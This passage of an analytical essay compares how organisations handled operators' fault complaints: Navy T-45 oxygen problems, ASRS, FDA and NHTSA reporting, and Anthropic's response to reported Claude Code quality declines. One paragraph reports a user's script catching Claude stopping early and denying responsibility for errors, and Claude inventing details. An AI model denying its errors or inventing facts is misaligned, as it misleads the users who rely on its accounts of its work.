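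*Navy Instructor Pilots Refusing to Fly Over Safety Concerns* (2017) reports that some instructors had kept flying but took off their oxygen masks after take-off. The Navy soon officially adopted a similar practice, limiting the T-45 to low altitudes and telling aircrew to disconnect their masks from the oxygen system. Grisales (2017), in *NASA*, reports that more than 100 instructors refused to fly. The Navy's figure of 51 covers a single day, so both figures could be right.

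The T-45 instructors got a response in five days, far faster than the F-22 pilots. About 40% of the day's aircrew cancelled their flights together, and the Navy could not train pilots without them. They were also protected, as Wilson was not, by an ordinary safety procedure that lets aircrew cancel a flight they judge too risky. The U.S. Pacific Fleet review found that they had used it properly.

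The instructors also had a good argument about risk. The Navy's formal assessment from January 2016 assumed that symptoms would come on slowly enough for at least one of the aircrew to notice, and that emergency oxygen would then allow a safe landing. Recent reports suggested otherwise. On 8 April, one training wing presented a new assessment to Vice Admiral Mike Shoemaker, the head of naval aviation, and he agreed that the old one did not capture the risk. Shoemaker came to the bases because of the cancellations, and the new assessment helped persuade him to extend the pause.

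Poor communication had also played a part. The instructors had been sharing their worries with one another by text message and social media, and the review found that leaders further from the instructors understood those worries less. This supports the view that warnings fail because nobody puts them together, although the training wings had told their admiral of serious concerns before the cancellations, and he had responded by bringing forward the engineers' visit.

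At a congressional hearing he chaired in February 2018, Representative Michael Turner said he was very concerned that pilots had to refuse to fly before leaders saw the need to intervene. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Addressing Physiological Episodes in Fighter, Attack, and Training Aircraft* (2019).

### NASA's criticism and the Navy's answer

Congress had ordered an independent review of the Navy's efforts in December 2016, before the T-45 cancellations. NASA carried it out and looked at the F/A-18, a Navy fighter whose pilots had made similar complaints. Clinton Cragg, who had also led NASA's review of the F-22, told the hearing that the Navy had directed most of its effort at the aircraft and too little at human physiology. He said the Navy had investigated a series of related episodes as isolated events, and that until recently no single person had been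 in charge.

The Navy had looked hard for defective parts in the F/A-18 but had gathered little evidence about what was happening to the pilots, which differs from the usual complaint that an organisation blames the operator. Grisales quotes NASA as reporting "a breakdown of trust in leadership within the pilot community", which NASA attributed partly to fixes that did not appear to work. In an addendum, NASA wrote that Boeing, the F/A-18's manufacturer, had shown "no initiative" to solve the problem. Boeing disputes this, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Finds Boeing Showed ‘No Initiative’ To Fix F/A-18 PEs*.

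The Navy's two investigation teams spent three years and $50 million. USNI News' *Navy Clear on Causes of Physiological Events in Pilots* (2020) reports that they collected more than 21,000 air samples and found only harmless traces of contaminants. The U.S. Navy says independent toxicologists evaluated about 1,800 compounds. The teams also rejected hypoxia as the cause, though NASA had believed it caused most F/A-18 episodes. They concluded that breathing concentrated oxygen through a mask, in bulky gear and a cramped cockpit, could tire pilots and alter their breathing enough to produce similar symptoms.

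The T-45's engine sometimes supplied too little air to the oxygen system. The Navy's team recommended straightening a pipe and making the engine run faster. With these changes and regular inspections, the rate of episodes fell by 96% from its peak in March 2017. Measuring from the worst month exaggerates the improvement, but the yearly count also fell, from 35 in the 2016 financial year to six in 2018. Flight restrictions and calmer pilots may explain some of the drop.

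The instructors were therefore right that the aircraft had a fault, but those who suspected contamination were wrong about what it was. The engineers treated their failure to find contaminants as evidence against the complaint, when it was evidence against only one explanation of the symptoms.

Measurement worked better in the F/A-18. Aircrew carried a small recorder that logged cockpit pressure, so the data did not depend on a confused pilot's memory. Analysts combined the data with maintenance records to find parts that were performing badly but had not yet failed. According to USNI News, pressure-related episodes fell by 80% after this programme began in January 2019, though the Navy was also replacing parts on a stricter schedule.

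### Comparing the cases

In the table, acceptance means the organisation admitted the equipment was at least partly at fault or stopped normal use of it. The times are approximate because the date of the first report is often unclear.

| Case | Time to acceptance | Decisive evidence | Who forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval gunnery | About 2 years | Hit records from ships using the new method | President Roosevelt |
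| Mark 14 torpedo | 8 months for the full depth error, about 21 for the contact exploder | Shots through a net and at cliffs, then drop tests | Lockwood, with King's support on depth |
| M16 rifle | About 21 months from the Army's message about cleaning | Test data on the powder | Congress |
| Therac-25 | 10 months | An overdose error reproduced on demand | A hospital physicist, then the FDA |
| Horizon | About 20 years | Evidence of bugs tested in court | 555 claimants and the High Court |
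| 737 MAX | Under 5 months from the first crash | A second crash | Aviation regulators |
| F-22 | About 3 years to the grounding, 4 to a cause | Breathing tests on the vest and filter | Air Force leaders, under pressure from pilots and Congress |
| T-45 | About 3 years to the pause, nearly 3 more to a cause | A revised risk assessment, then airflow tests | Instructors who cancelled flights |

In every case, someone outside the responsible office applied pressure, which fits the self-protection view. It also mattered whether that outsider could compel the organisation to act. The High Court could settle the dispute over Horizon, whereas the Air Force kept its opinion of Haney despite the inspector general's objections.

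Reproducing the failure seems to be most persuasive when the maker does it on its own equipment. The Therac-25's maker changed its position within days of a physicist telling its engineers how to produce the error. The Bureau of Ordnance could have watched continuous-aim firing on a ship but relied instead on its test on land. An operator who can reproduce a fault should therefore send the maker exact instructions and ask it to repeat the test under the same conditions.

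There is little sign that makers are more willing to listen when the fix is simple. Sims proposed fairly modest changes to gears and sights, and the bureau still refused. The Navy discovered the T-45's simple remedies only after it had taken the complaints seriously, so their simplicity cannot be why it listened.

Refusing to use a system can work quickly, but it is not a practical option for many operators. A submarine captain in wartime could not leave his torpedoes behind, and a sub-postmaster who stopped using Horizon would have had to stop trading.

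### Research on recall decisions

Experiments can show how changing one fact affects a manager's decision, which case histories cannot. *The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018) describes an experiment with 167 managers from a large medical device company, repeated with 614 people recruited online. Participants were less likely to recall a product if a doctor could detect the defect before using it, and more likely to recall it if they understood the root cause.

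Both tendencies can be reasonable. A visible defect should hurt fewer patients, and a company that knows the cause can work out which products to recall. But a doctor in a hurry may miss a visible defect, and a device can be unsafe even if its maker cannot explain why it fails. Operators who report intermittent faults are particularly disadvantaged because the cause is usually discovered last. The Air Force grounded the F-22 without knowing the cause, but only after a death and three years of reports.

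In a second study, Ball and colleagues examined how 372 people recruited online reached their decisions. Whether a defect could be detected affected both how much harm participants expected and how costly they thought a recall would be, and expected harm had more influence on the decision. Understanding the root cause affected the decision partly by changing how costly they thought the recall would be. The study did not include managers, who might give more weight to cost when their own careers are at stake.

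These judgements matter because companies issue nearly all medical recalls in the United States voluntarily, as Ball explains in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*. Ujjal Mukherjee told the University of Illinois that delays are all too common. In a statistical study of recall decisions, described by RT Magazine, he and Kingshuk Sinha found that device companies tended to wait too long even when they had the relevant information. "Clearly there is under-reaction", Sinha said. If so, bringing the warnings together would not be enough to make companies act in time.

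Outside inspectors can also become less effective. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* describes a study of 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years. Inspection results predicted later recalls well only when the inspector was visiting the plant for the first time. Familiarity may make inspectors less alert or more trusting. The study was observational, so plants that had the same inspector again may have differed in other ways. Still, sending a new inspector each time would be cheap to try, since Ball estimates it would cost the FDA less than $1 million a year.

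Companies can also recall too much. Toyota's recalls over unintended acceleration addressed real defects, the floor mats and sticky pedals, so they are a poor example of this, although Ball and colleagues suggest them as a possible one.

### Why famous cases mislead

Every case in the table is well known partly because the operators were right, at least that there was a fault. Few people write books about crews that wrongly blamed their equipment for months.

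Suppose there are 1,000 long disputes between operators and makers, and the operators are right in 100 of them. If half of those 100 become famous, but only 1% of the other 900 do, there will be 50 famous cases in which the operators were right and 9 in which they were wrong. A reader who knew only the famous cases would think operators are right in about 85% of such disputes, when the true figure is 10%.

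Any list of what makes organisations listen is also biased by which cases become known and get studied. Sims is famous because Roosevelt backed him. Another officer may have been equally right but remained unknown because he never found a patron. Other officers may have found a patron and been wrong. Sims was often wrong about other technical matters, but Morison chose to study the one on which he was right.

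Pressure has also brought attention to mistaken reports. The press supported drivers who blamed Toyota's electronics for unintended acceleration, and NASA investigated, though most of the drivers whose crashes were examined had pressed the wrong pedal. A manager who accepts a report because a senator telephoned still has very little evidence of whether it is true.

For a fair sample, researchers would have to select reports without regard to how they turned out. They could draw at random from every serious report that several makers received in a given period, including those the makers closed or fixed at once. Investigators who did not know the maker's verdict would then look for the cause. The researchers would also record when each operator gained a patron, refused to use the equipment or reproduced the fault, to compare true reports with false ones.

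The sample would have to be large. If 5% of reports came from a real defect, researchers would need about 2,000 reports to find 100 that did. They would also have to follow the reports for a long time, because researchers who ended a study of Horizon after ten years would have counted many honest sub-postmasters as thieves.

The Navy's records on the T-45 come closer to this than the famous cases do, because they cover all the episodes reported since December 2011. By 2017, the Navy had classified 81 of the 112 episodes. It attributed 48% of those 81 to aircraft failures or human factors and 28% to possible contamination, and found 24% inconclusive. Because the first category combines aircraft faults with pilots' fatigue, diet and mistakes, the figures cannot show how often the pilots were to blame. The possible contamination category covers about 23 reports, but the Navy later ruled out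 contamination as a cause.

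## Whether independent reporting systems work

Most of the operators in these disputes had to report to the organisation that had designed or chosen the equipment. One remedy is to have a different organisation receive the reports. American aviation has done this since 1976, when NASA, which neither licenses pilots nor sells airliners, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The US systems for medical devices and cars rely more on manufacturers, who must by law report to regulators on their own products.

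Three useful tests of each system are whether it brings in more reports, whether it finds defects sooner and whether anyone has to act on what it finds.

### Why the regulator could not run it

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper in favour of confidential reporting, the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots. The FAA heard about it too, NASA adds, but there was no accepted way to pass such a warning quickly to other airlines.

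In spring 1975, the FAA opened its own reporting scheme and promised not to punish people for most of the violations they reported. Few people trusted it, and most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces some of the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. The FAA could also fine pilots or suspend their licences, so a pilot who reported flying at the wrong height was admitting a violation to the agency that enforced the rules.

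The FAA then asked NASA to take over. NASA's researchers were already studying human error in aviation and had no power to punish anyone. The pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the new system after some changes, one of which removed the make and model of aircraft from the database. This may have reassured people, but investigators need that information to find a defective type of aircraft. The restriction does not seem to have lasted, since by about 2002 NASA was issuing alerts about particular makes and models.

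### What happens to a report

A pilot who almost turns onto the wrong taxiway because rain hides the markings can describe the incident on a form, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read every report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.

If an aviation safety report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department with the reporter's name on it. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB, also with the name. For other reports, an analyst may telephone the reporter for details. The analyst then returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of having reported. The staff remove anything else that could identify the reporter, combine the report with any others about the same event, and destroy the original. NASA keeps a basic category for every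 report, but fewer than 20% enter the main database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can correct it. In 2023, an alert about taxiway markings in Los Angeles led the airport to promise a larger painted cross. Another led the FAA to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. An FAA office replied to a third, about procedures in Charlotte, that the airport already knew and that a controller had given the crew wrong instructions.

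ASRS analysts do not investigate reports. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote when he directed ASRS, explains that they may not contact other people to confirm or refute a report. Once ASRS has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the pilot further questions either. The physicist at Tyler could not have reproduced the Therac-25's fault from an anonymous report alone. ASRS is therefore better at showing that crews keep finding something confusing than at establishing whether a particular piece of equipment failed.

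### How much protection reporters need

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" prevents the FAA from using the report itself against anyone. "Transactional immunity" protects people from punishment for the incident even if the FAA learns of it some other way. At first, one report filed on time gave everyone involved transactional immunity.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish transactional immunity. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman who examined the FAA's figures replied that in about 28% of the blocked cases, the agency had missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed.

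The compromise protects only the person who files. Under the present rule, the FAA may record a violation but will not fine or suspend the reporter if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also file within 10 days and have no other recorded violation in the previous five years.

Reports kept increasing after the FAA narrowed the immunity. ASRS averaged about 400 a month at first, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?* gives an average of 2,850 a month from 1988. The increase doesn't show that immunity is unimportant, because pilots still had some and there were more flights to report on. Reynard thought a system might succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

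### What 2.3 million reports show

ASRS seems to have increased reporting. Its designers expected 2,000 reports a year and soon received more than 5,000. The FAA's own scheme had offered similar immunity a year earlier and attracted few reports. This contrast is the best evidence for an independent receiver, although the unions' support and the new anonymity rules probably also helped. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million.

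Most incidents may still go unreported. *A House of Cards at 30,000 Feet*, published by the aviation data company AviatorDB, cites a 2024 academic study that put the share of unreported near-misses at 97 to 99%. It does not name the study, so the figure is hard to assess. But if each near-miss had an independent 2% chance of being reported, a hazard that had caused 50 near-misses would have a 64% chance of appearing in at least one report, and a hazard that had caused 150 would have a 95% chance. A system like this can detect a common hazard even if people report very few near-misses, but it will often miss the first few.

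Voluntary reports cannot show how common a hazard is because, as NASA warns, they are not a representative sample. AviatorDB's *Federal Data Shows 61% Surge in Near-Misses* (2026) nevertheless treats a rise in reported near-collisions since 2019 as a rise in near-collisions. Some of the rise may be real, but pilots and controllers may also have become more willing to report.

It is harder to say whether ASRS finds hazards sooner. In its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, it received 1,464 reports and sent 130 alerts. Recipients answered 108, and action was under way on 70. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts, so the rate fell from about one alert per 11 reports to one per 246. Perhaps the obvious hazards are gone, or the analysts have become more selective. Only five of the 36 alerts concerned aircraft or their equipment, while 13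 concerned airports.

Bond claimed that the FAA's regional directors had unanimously told him ASRS produced no significant information they did not already have. He was trying to weaken the system at the time, and the aviation organisations disagreed. The FAA could settle much of this dispute by recording, for each alert, whether it already knew about the hazard and since when. Of the three alerts from 2023, the Charlotte alert would support Bond's claim, while the one about the faulty chart would probably weaken it.

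NASA says ASRS considerably influenced the rule banning unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of a flight, and helped start the development of collision-warning systems. NASA does not estimate how much later these would have arrived without ASRS, and it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Reynard thinks it is reasonable to believe that ASRS has saved lives, and it probably has, but the size of its archive is not evidence of that.

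Nobody has to act on an alert, and 40% of users took action in response to one, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of a talk by a later ASRS director. A hazard can therefore be recorded for years without being fixed. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to AviatorDB's account of the NTSB investigation, a helicopter route had stayed open despite 14 years of documented near-misses. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* reports that a National Academies review in November 2026 found the FAA and the Army had not done enough to identify and address recurring collision risks.

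AviatorDB also found several ASRS reports from 2025 about near-misses at New York's LaGuardia Airport, where a jet hit a fire engine in March 2026 and both pilots died. This is weaker evidence of a missed warning, because other busy airports may have as many such reports and no fatal accident. AviatorDB would need to compare LaGuardia with those airports.

### Medical devices

A medical device maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. If the maker must act urgently to prevent serious harm, it has five working days. Hospitals now have reporting duties too.

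The rules include use error among the ways a device may contribute to an event, so a manufacturer cannot lawfully leave a death unreported because a nurse pressed the wrong key. But the manufacturer still judges whether the device may have contributed, writes most of the report, and supplies the date on which it learned of the event.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined how often manufacturers met the 30-day reporting deadline, using more than 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 600,000 reports, or 13.6%, arrived late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. More than two-thirds of the late reports came over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

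Nearly a third of medical device adverse event reports were late or had missing or invalid dates, according to Schneider's *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (2025). The reports with missing or invalid dates may or may not have been late. Three manufacturers sent about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025), so a few companies' backlogs may explain much of the delay. Infusion pumps were among the devices with many late reports, according to HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* (2025).

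Reports that arrive on time can also be misclassified. In 2021, Lalani and colleagues searched the text of the FDA's reports and estimated that about 31,000 described a patient's death but were labelled as something else, such as an injury or malfunction, so a search limited to reports labelled as deaths would have missed them.

For about two decades, the FDA also let some makers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports, and it kept these summaries out of its public database. The reason was sensible enough, since analysts learn very little from the ten-thousandth report of a known fault. But Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that makers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database held 84 reports and the hidden one held almost 10,000 reports of malfunctions, so a surgeon who looked up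 staplers would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old data.

Compulsory reporting clearly produces more reports, with device makers filing about ten times as many a month as ASRS receives. It is much less clear that this helps the FDA find defects sooner, and a report does not oblige the FDA to order a recall. In an editorial quoted by BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), other researchers argue for "active surveillance", which means searching data from routine medical care for signs of harm. This would not depend on a maker suspecting its own device.

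The FDA may also have fewer people to read the reports, because the US health department announced plans in March 2025 to cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency. Everhart suggested that journalists ask FDA staff how their workload had changed, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

### Cars

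NHTSA receives complaints directly from drivers, so it doesn't depend on manufacturers to pass them on. Since the early 2000s, manufacturers have also had to send it "early warning" data, such as counts of deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. A few complaints can be enough to start an investigation, as they were with Toyota's floor mats.

Both channels failed with the General Motors ignition switch. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015) attributes at least 124 deaths to the defect. Automotive Fleet reports that NHTSA had data on the switch as early as 2003, and that in 2007 its staff considered the airbag failures and decided not to investigate. The government later asked the auditors of the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, to find out what had gone wrong.

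Auditors from the DOT Office of Inspector General found problems at every stage. Manufacturers had to sort possible defects in an average of more than 15,000 components into 24 categories, or about 625 components per category. The office told the Senate that this left manufacturers wide discretion. Two manufacturers, or two employees of the same one, could put the same fault in different categories. NHTSA did not adequately verify what manufacturers sent.

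NHTSA also had no statistical baseline for the early-warning data. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) explains that NHTSA staff had not worked out what their test results would look like without defects, so they could not tell an unusual number of reports from random variation.

Even a clear signal might not have led to an investigation, because NHTSA's staff had not agreed on how to decide when to open one. The auditors concluded that the agency had overlooked significant safety concerns. NHTSA accepted all 17 of their recommendations, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. A later audit, quoted in the Center for Auto Safety's *Department of Transportation Inspector General Audit of NHTSA Office of Defects Investigation*, found that NHTSA had modernised its data systems but missed its deadlines for all five types of investigation examined.

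### Noise, and what it costs to deal with it

Critics of open reporting often object that it buries important reports under trivial and mistaken ones. NHTSA received roughly 330 complaints a day in 2015, and the auditors found that the agency did not screen them thoroughly. One person reading them all in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute and a half for each. Public databases of AI incidents face the same objection.

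ASRS seems to have less of this problem. Its advisory committee had a sample of reports tested, and 97% were relevant to aviation safety. Nobody checks whether the reports are correct, though. Most of the reporters are trained professionals, so the system might not work as well with drivers or patients. Reynard adds that his staff could not define a trivial report, because some that looked trivial alone later helped reveal a serious problem.

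Structured forms are the usual way to reduce noise, but it matters who chooses the category. Pilots describe events to ASRS in their own words, and an analyst who knows the subject then classifies each event. In the early-warning system, the manufacturer chooses the category and may have a reason to prefer a harmless one.

Trained analysts are fairly cheap. NASA put the potential value of its contract for ASRS and a similar railway system at about $38.4 million over five years. At 120,000 aviation reports a year, that is at most $64 a report, though most reports get only the initial screening. At the same price, NHTSA could have screened its 2015 complaints for about $5 million, not including the cost of inspecting cars.

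An earlier ASRS director told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997 while reports reached record numbers, and that only 20% were fully processed. In June 2025 the government asked the public how effective ASRS was, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA raised the spending limit on the ASRS contract in February 2026, according to SamSearch's *ASRS and Related Reporting Systems* (2026). NASA as a whole was losing more than 4,000 employees, according to Flying's *More Than 4,000 Personnel to Leave NASA*. This may have affected ASRS less than other programmes because a contractor has long done most of the report processing.

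## How AI developers handled complaints that their models had got worse

Someone whose AI model starts giving worse answers usually has to report it to the company that runs it, whereas a pilot can report a fault to NASA. The company has the servers, test results and usage figures, while the user often has only an impression. Users of Anthropic's Claude models were right twice within a year that something had gone wrong, and both times the company took weeks to find the cause.

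### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first tell these reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent, and found three bugs.

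The first fault dated from 5 August, when Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of the model that could handle much longer conversations. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how work was spread across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected.

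About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and each independently, someone who made 50 requests would have a 33% chance of being affected. In practice, once a wrong server had answered a user, that user's follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, so honest reports contradicted each other.

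On 25 August, a faulty configuration introduced a second bug. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error.

The third bug was in a compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for its chips. The bug could drop the most likely token from the candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. As with the Mark 14 torpedo, correcting one fault exposed another. Whether the bug appeared depended on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

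Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still score well on a benchmark. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

Anthropic sometimes acted on a suspected fault without reproducing it. Its engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there anyway. They also undid it on Opus 3, an older model, after noticing that users' complaints matched the bug. This resembles the space engineers' practice of replacing every part that could have caused a failure, though undoing a software change takes much less work.

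Anthropic's first public notice described a smaller problem than the misdirected requests, which continued for about a month before the company began to deploy a fix. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the independent developer Simon Willison, quotes the notice as saying that a faulty update had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Willison thought this worth mentioning because complaints about declining models often prove unfounded.

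### Why AI faults are hard to reproduce

An AI developer can't reproduce a user's failure as directly as a mechanic can test the radio that a crew complained about, because the model's output is partly random. The same request may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even when nothing is broken.

Randomness makes small declines hard to detect. Suppose a change lowers a model's success rate on a set of tasks from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 2,900 independent attempts with each version, and few users could run that many.

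Chance can also create the appearance of a decline. If a tool succeeds 90% of the time, about 35% of new users will succeed on their first ten attempts. When they later see failures at the normal rate, they may conclude that the company has changed the model. A developer can still look for unusual clusters of complaints, as a car maker can with reports of stalled engines.

Users may also be describing different systems under one name. Besides the model, a tool like Claude Code includes a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and lets it read and edit files. Developers update the model, the harness and the default settings at different times, and they test some changes on only a fraction of users. Two people who report the same problem on the same day may therefore have different versions of several parts. Users often can't go back to last month's version, so they have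 to compare today's answers with old logs or their memories.

### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Claude can reason at length before it answers, which usually improves the answer but takes time and uses tokens. In Claude Code, an "effort" setting controls how much it reasons. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had reduced quality only slightly on most tasks. The company told users about the change in a message inside the program.

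Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. On 6 March, Boris Cherny, who leads the product, posted that users could change the effort setting at any time. This was correct, and probably enough for people whose only problem was the new default. But *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some paying customers of related Anthropic products could not change it. It also quoted a Microsoft research manager who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy".

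On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a second fault. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

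### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint came on 2 April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chip maker AMD's AI group. According to VentureBeat, she posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on GitHub, a site for sharing code and reporting bugs. The data came from the logs of a programmer, Ben Vanik, who had Claude write the analysis. He published the text under his username in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

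Its best measure was the number of times Claude read a file per edit. The ratio was 6.6 up to 12 February, then fell to 2.8 over the next few weeks and to 2.0 after 8 March. A programmer who edits code without reading what surrounds it is more likely to break something. The measure also came from a record of Claude's actions, so it didn't depend on how frustrated anyone felt.

However, Vanik was expanding his work at the same time, from one to three concurrent sessions in February to at times ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. Judging by the percentages in the analysis, the good period contained only about 1,200 edits and the worst about 15,000. Some of the change may therefore be due to differences in the work.

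Other figures in the analysis are weaker. Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude stopping early or denying responsibility for errors, and according to the analysis it caught 173 cases after 8 March and none before. But he wrote it in response to this behaviour, so there may have been no earlier catches only because the script did not exist yet. The catches also add up to 149 when listed by type and 176 when listed by day, rather than 173. According to the analysis, Claude received 80 times as many requests in March as in February, but the February total of 1,498 is far below the 5,608 prompts Vanik entered that month, so some logs were probably missing.

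The most widely shared figure was a 67% fall in the length of Claude's reasoning by late February. Anthropic began hiding the reasoning from users in March, so the analysis estimated its length from a digital signature attached to each block of reasoning. The length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the visible reasoning. But the visible reasoning may have been a summary, which could have become shorter without Claude reasoning less.

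Cherny posted the same reply on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He thanked Laurenzo for the analysis and said that hiding the reasoning had changed only the display, which had probably misled the analysis. The display change can't explain why Claude read fewer files, or why the decline began in February, before Anthropic hid anything. Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced the reasoning. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model set how long it thinks, took effect on 9 February, and the default effort fell to medium in early March. He explained how to reverse both.

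Vanik answered that he was already using maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If he had used those settings throughout, neither change explains his results, but he did not say when he had chosen them.

Another user sent Cherny the reference codes for five bad sessions. After reading the transcripts, Cherny confirmed, again as bcherny, that every request had used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause and suggested switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the codes tried it and soon reported more poor results.

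Once Cherny had specific sessions to examine, he moved from explaining the settings to investigating a possible fault. By then Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's report on GitHub, and users on Hacker News asked why it stayed closed.

### The postmortem of 23 April

Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and fixed the deletion bug on 10 April. VentureBeat, describing the program's list of changes, mentioned only business customers and those who paid by usage as getting high effort on the first date, so individual subscribers may have waited longer.

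On 16 April, Anthropic introduced a third fault, an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Three days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described all three changes. The company said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had helped it find the causes. It also explained why its own staff had missed the deletion bug. Many of them used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate display change hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

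Anthropic called sessions left idle for an hour a "corner case". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones. The Therac-25's maker similarly failed to account for how fast practised operators typed.

The postmortem does not explain the earliest part of Laurenzo's complaint, because none of the three changes had happened in February. Adaptive thinking had begun by then, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes. The lower default could have contributed to the decline in March. Her data ended on 1 April, so they covered only a week of the deletion bug and none of the third fault.

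The company's public replies also lagged behind its fixes. On 11 April, the day after Anthropic fixed the deletion bug, its employee Thariq Shihipar said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about Claude's decline. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that Anthropic had answered a question about the complaints by pointing to Cherny's 6 March post about changing the setting. Both replies may have been accurate, but a user whose Claude Code had been forgetting its own reasoning would have learned nothing about the problem from them.

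Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had initially implied that users were largely to blame. Several users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic denied that it had not been transparent, noting that it had documented the causes in full. In his recorded replies, Cherny was polite, disclosed real changes and asked for evidence, far more than the Bureau of Ordnance did for submarine crews. But he started by assuming that Claude Code worked as intended and that users needed to adjust it.

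A faster acknowledgement would have helped even without a diagnosis. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), said that during an incident developers most value hearing that someone is investigating. The postmortem came seven weeks after the first change, and until then programmers could not know whether to blame the tool, the settings or their own instructions.

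### What users got right and what remains disputed

The complaints mixed observations with guesses about the cause, and the observations held up better.

| What users claimed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Claude Code had got worse | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| It forgot things and repeated itself | Confirmed, with a bug as the cause |
| Usage limits ran out faster | Probably the same bug, according to Anthropic |
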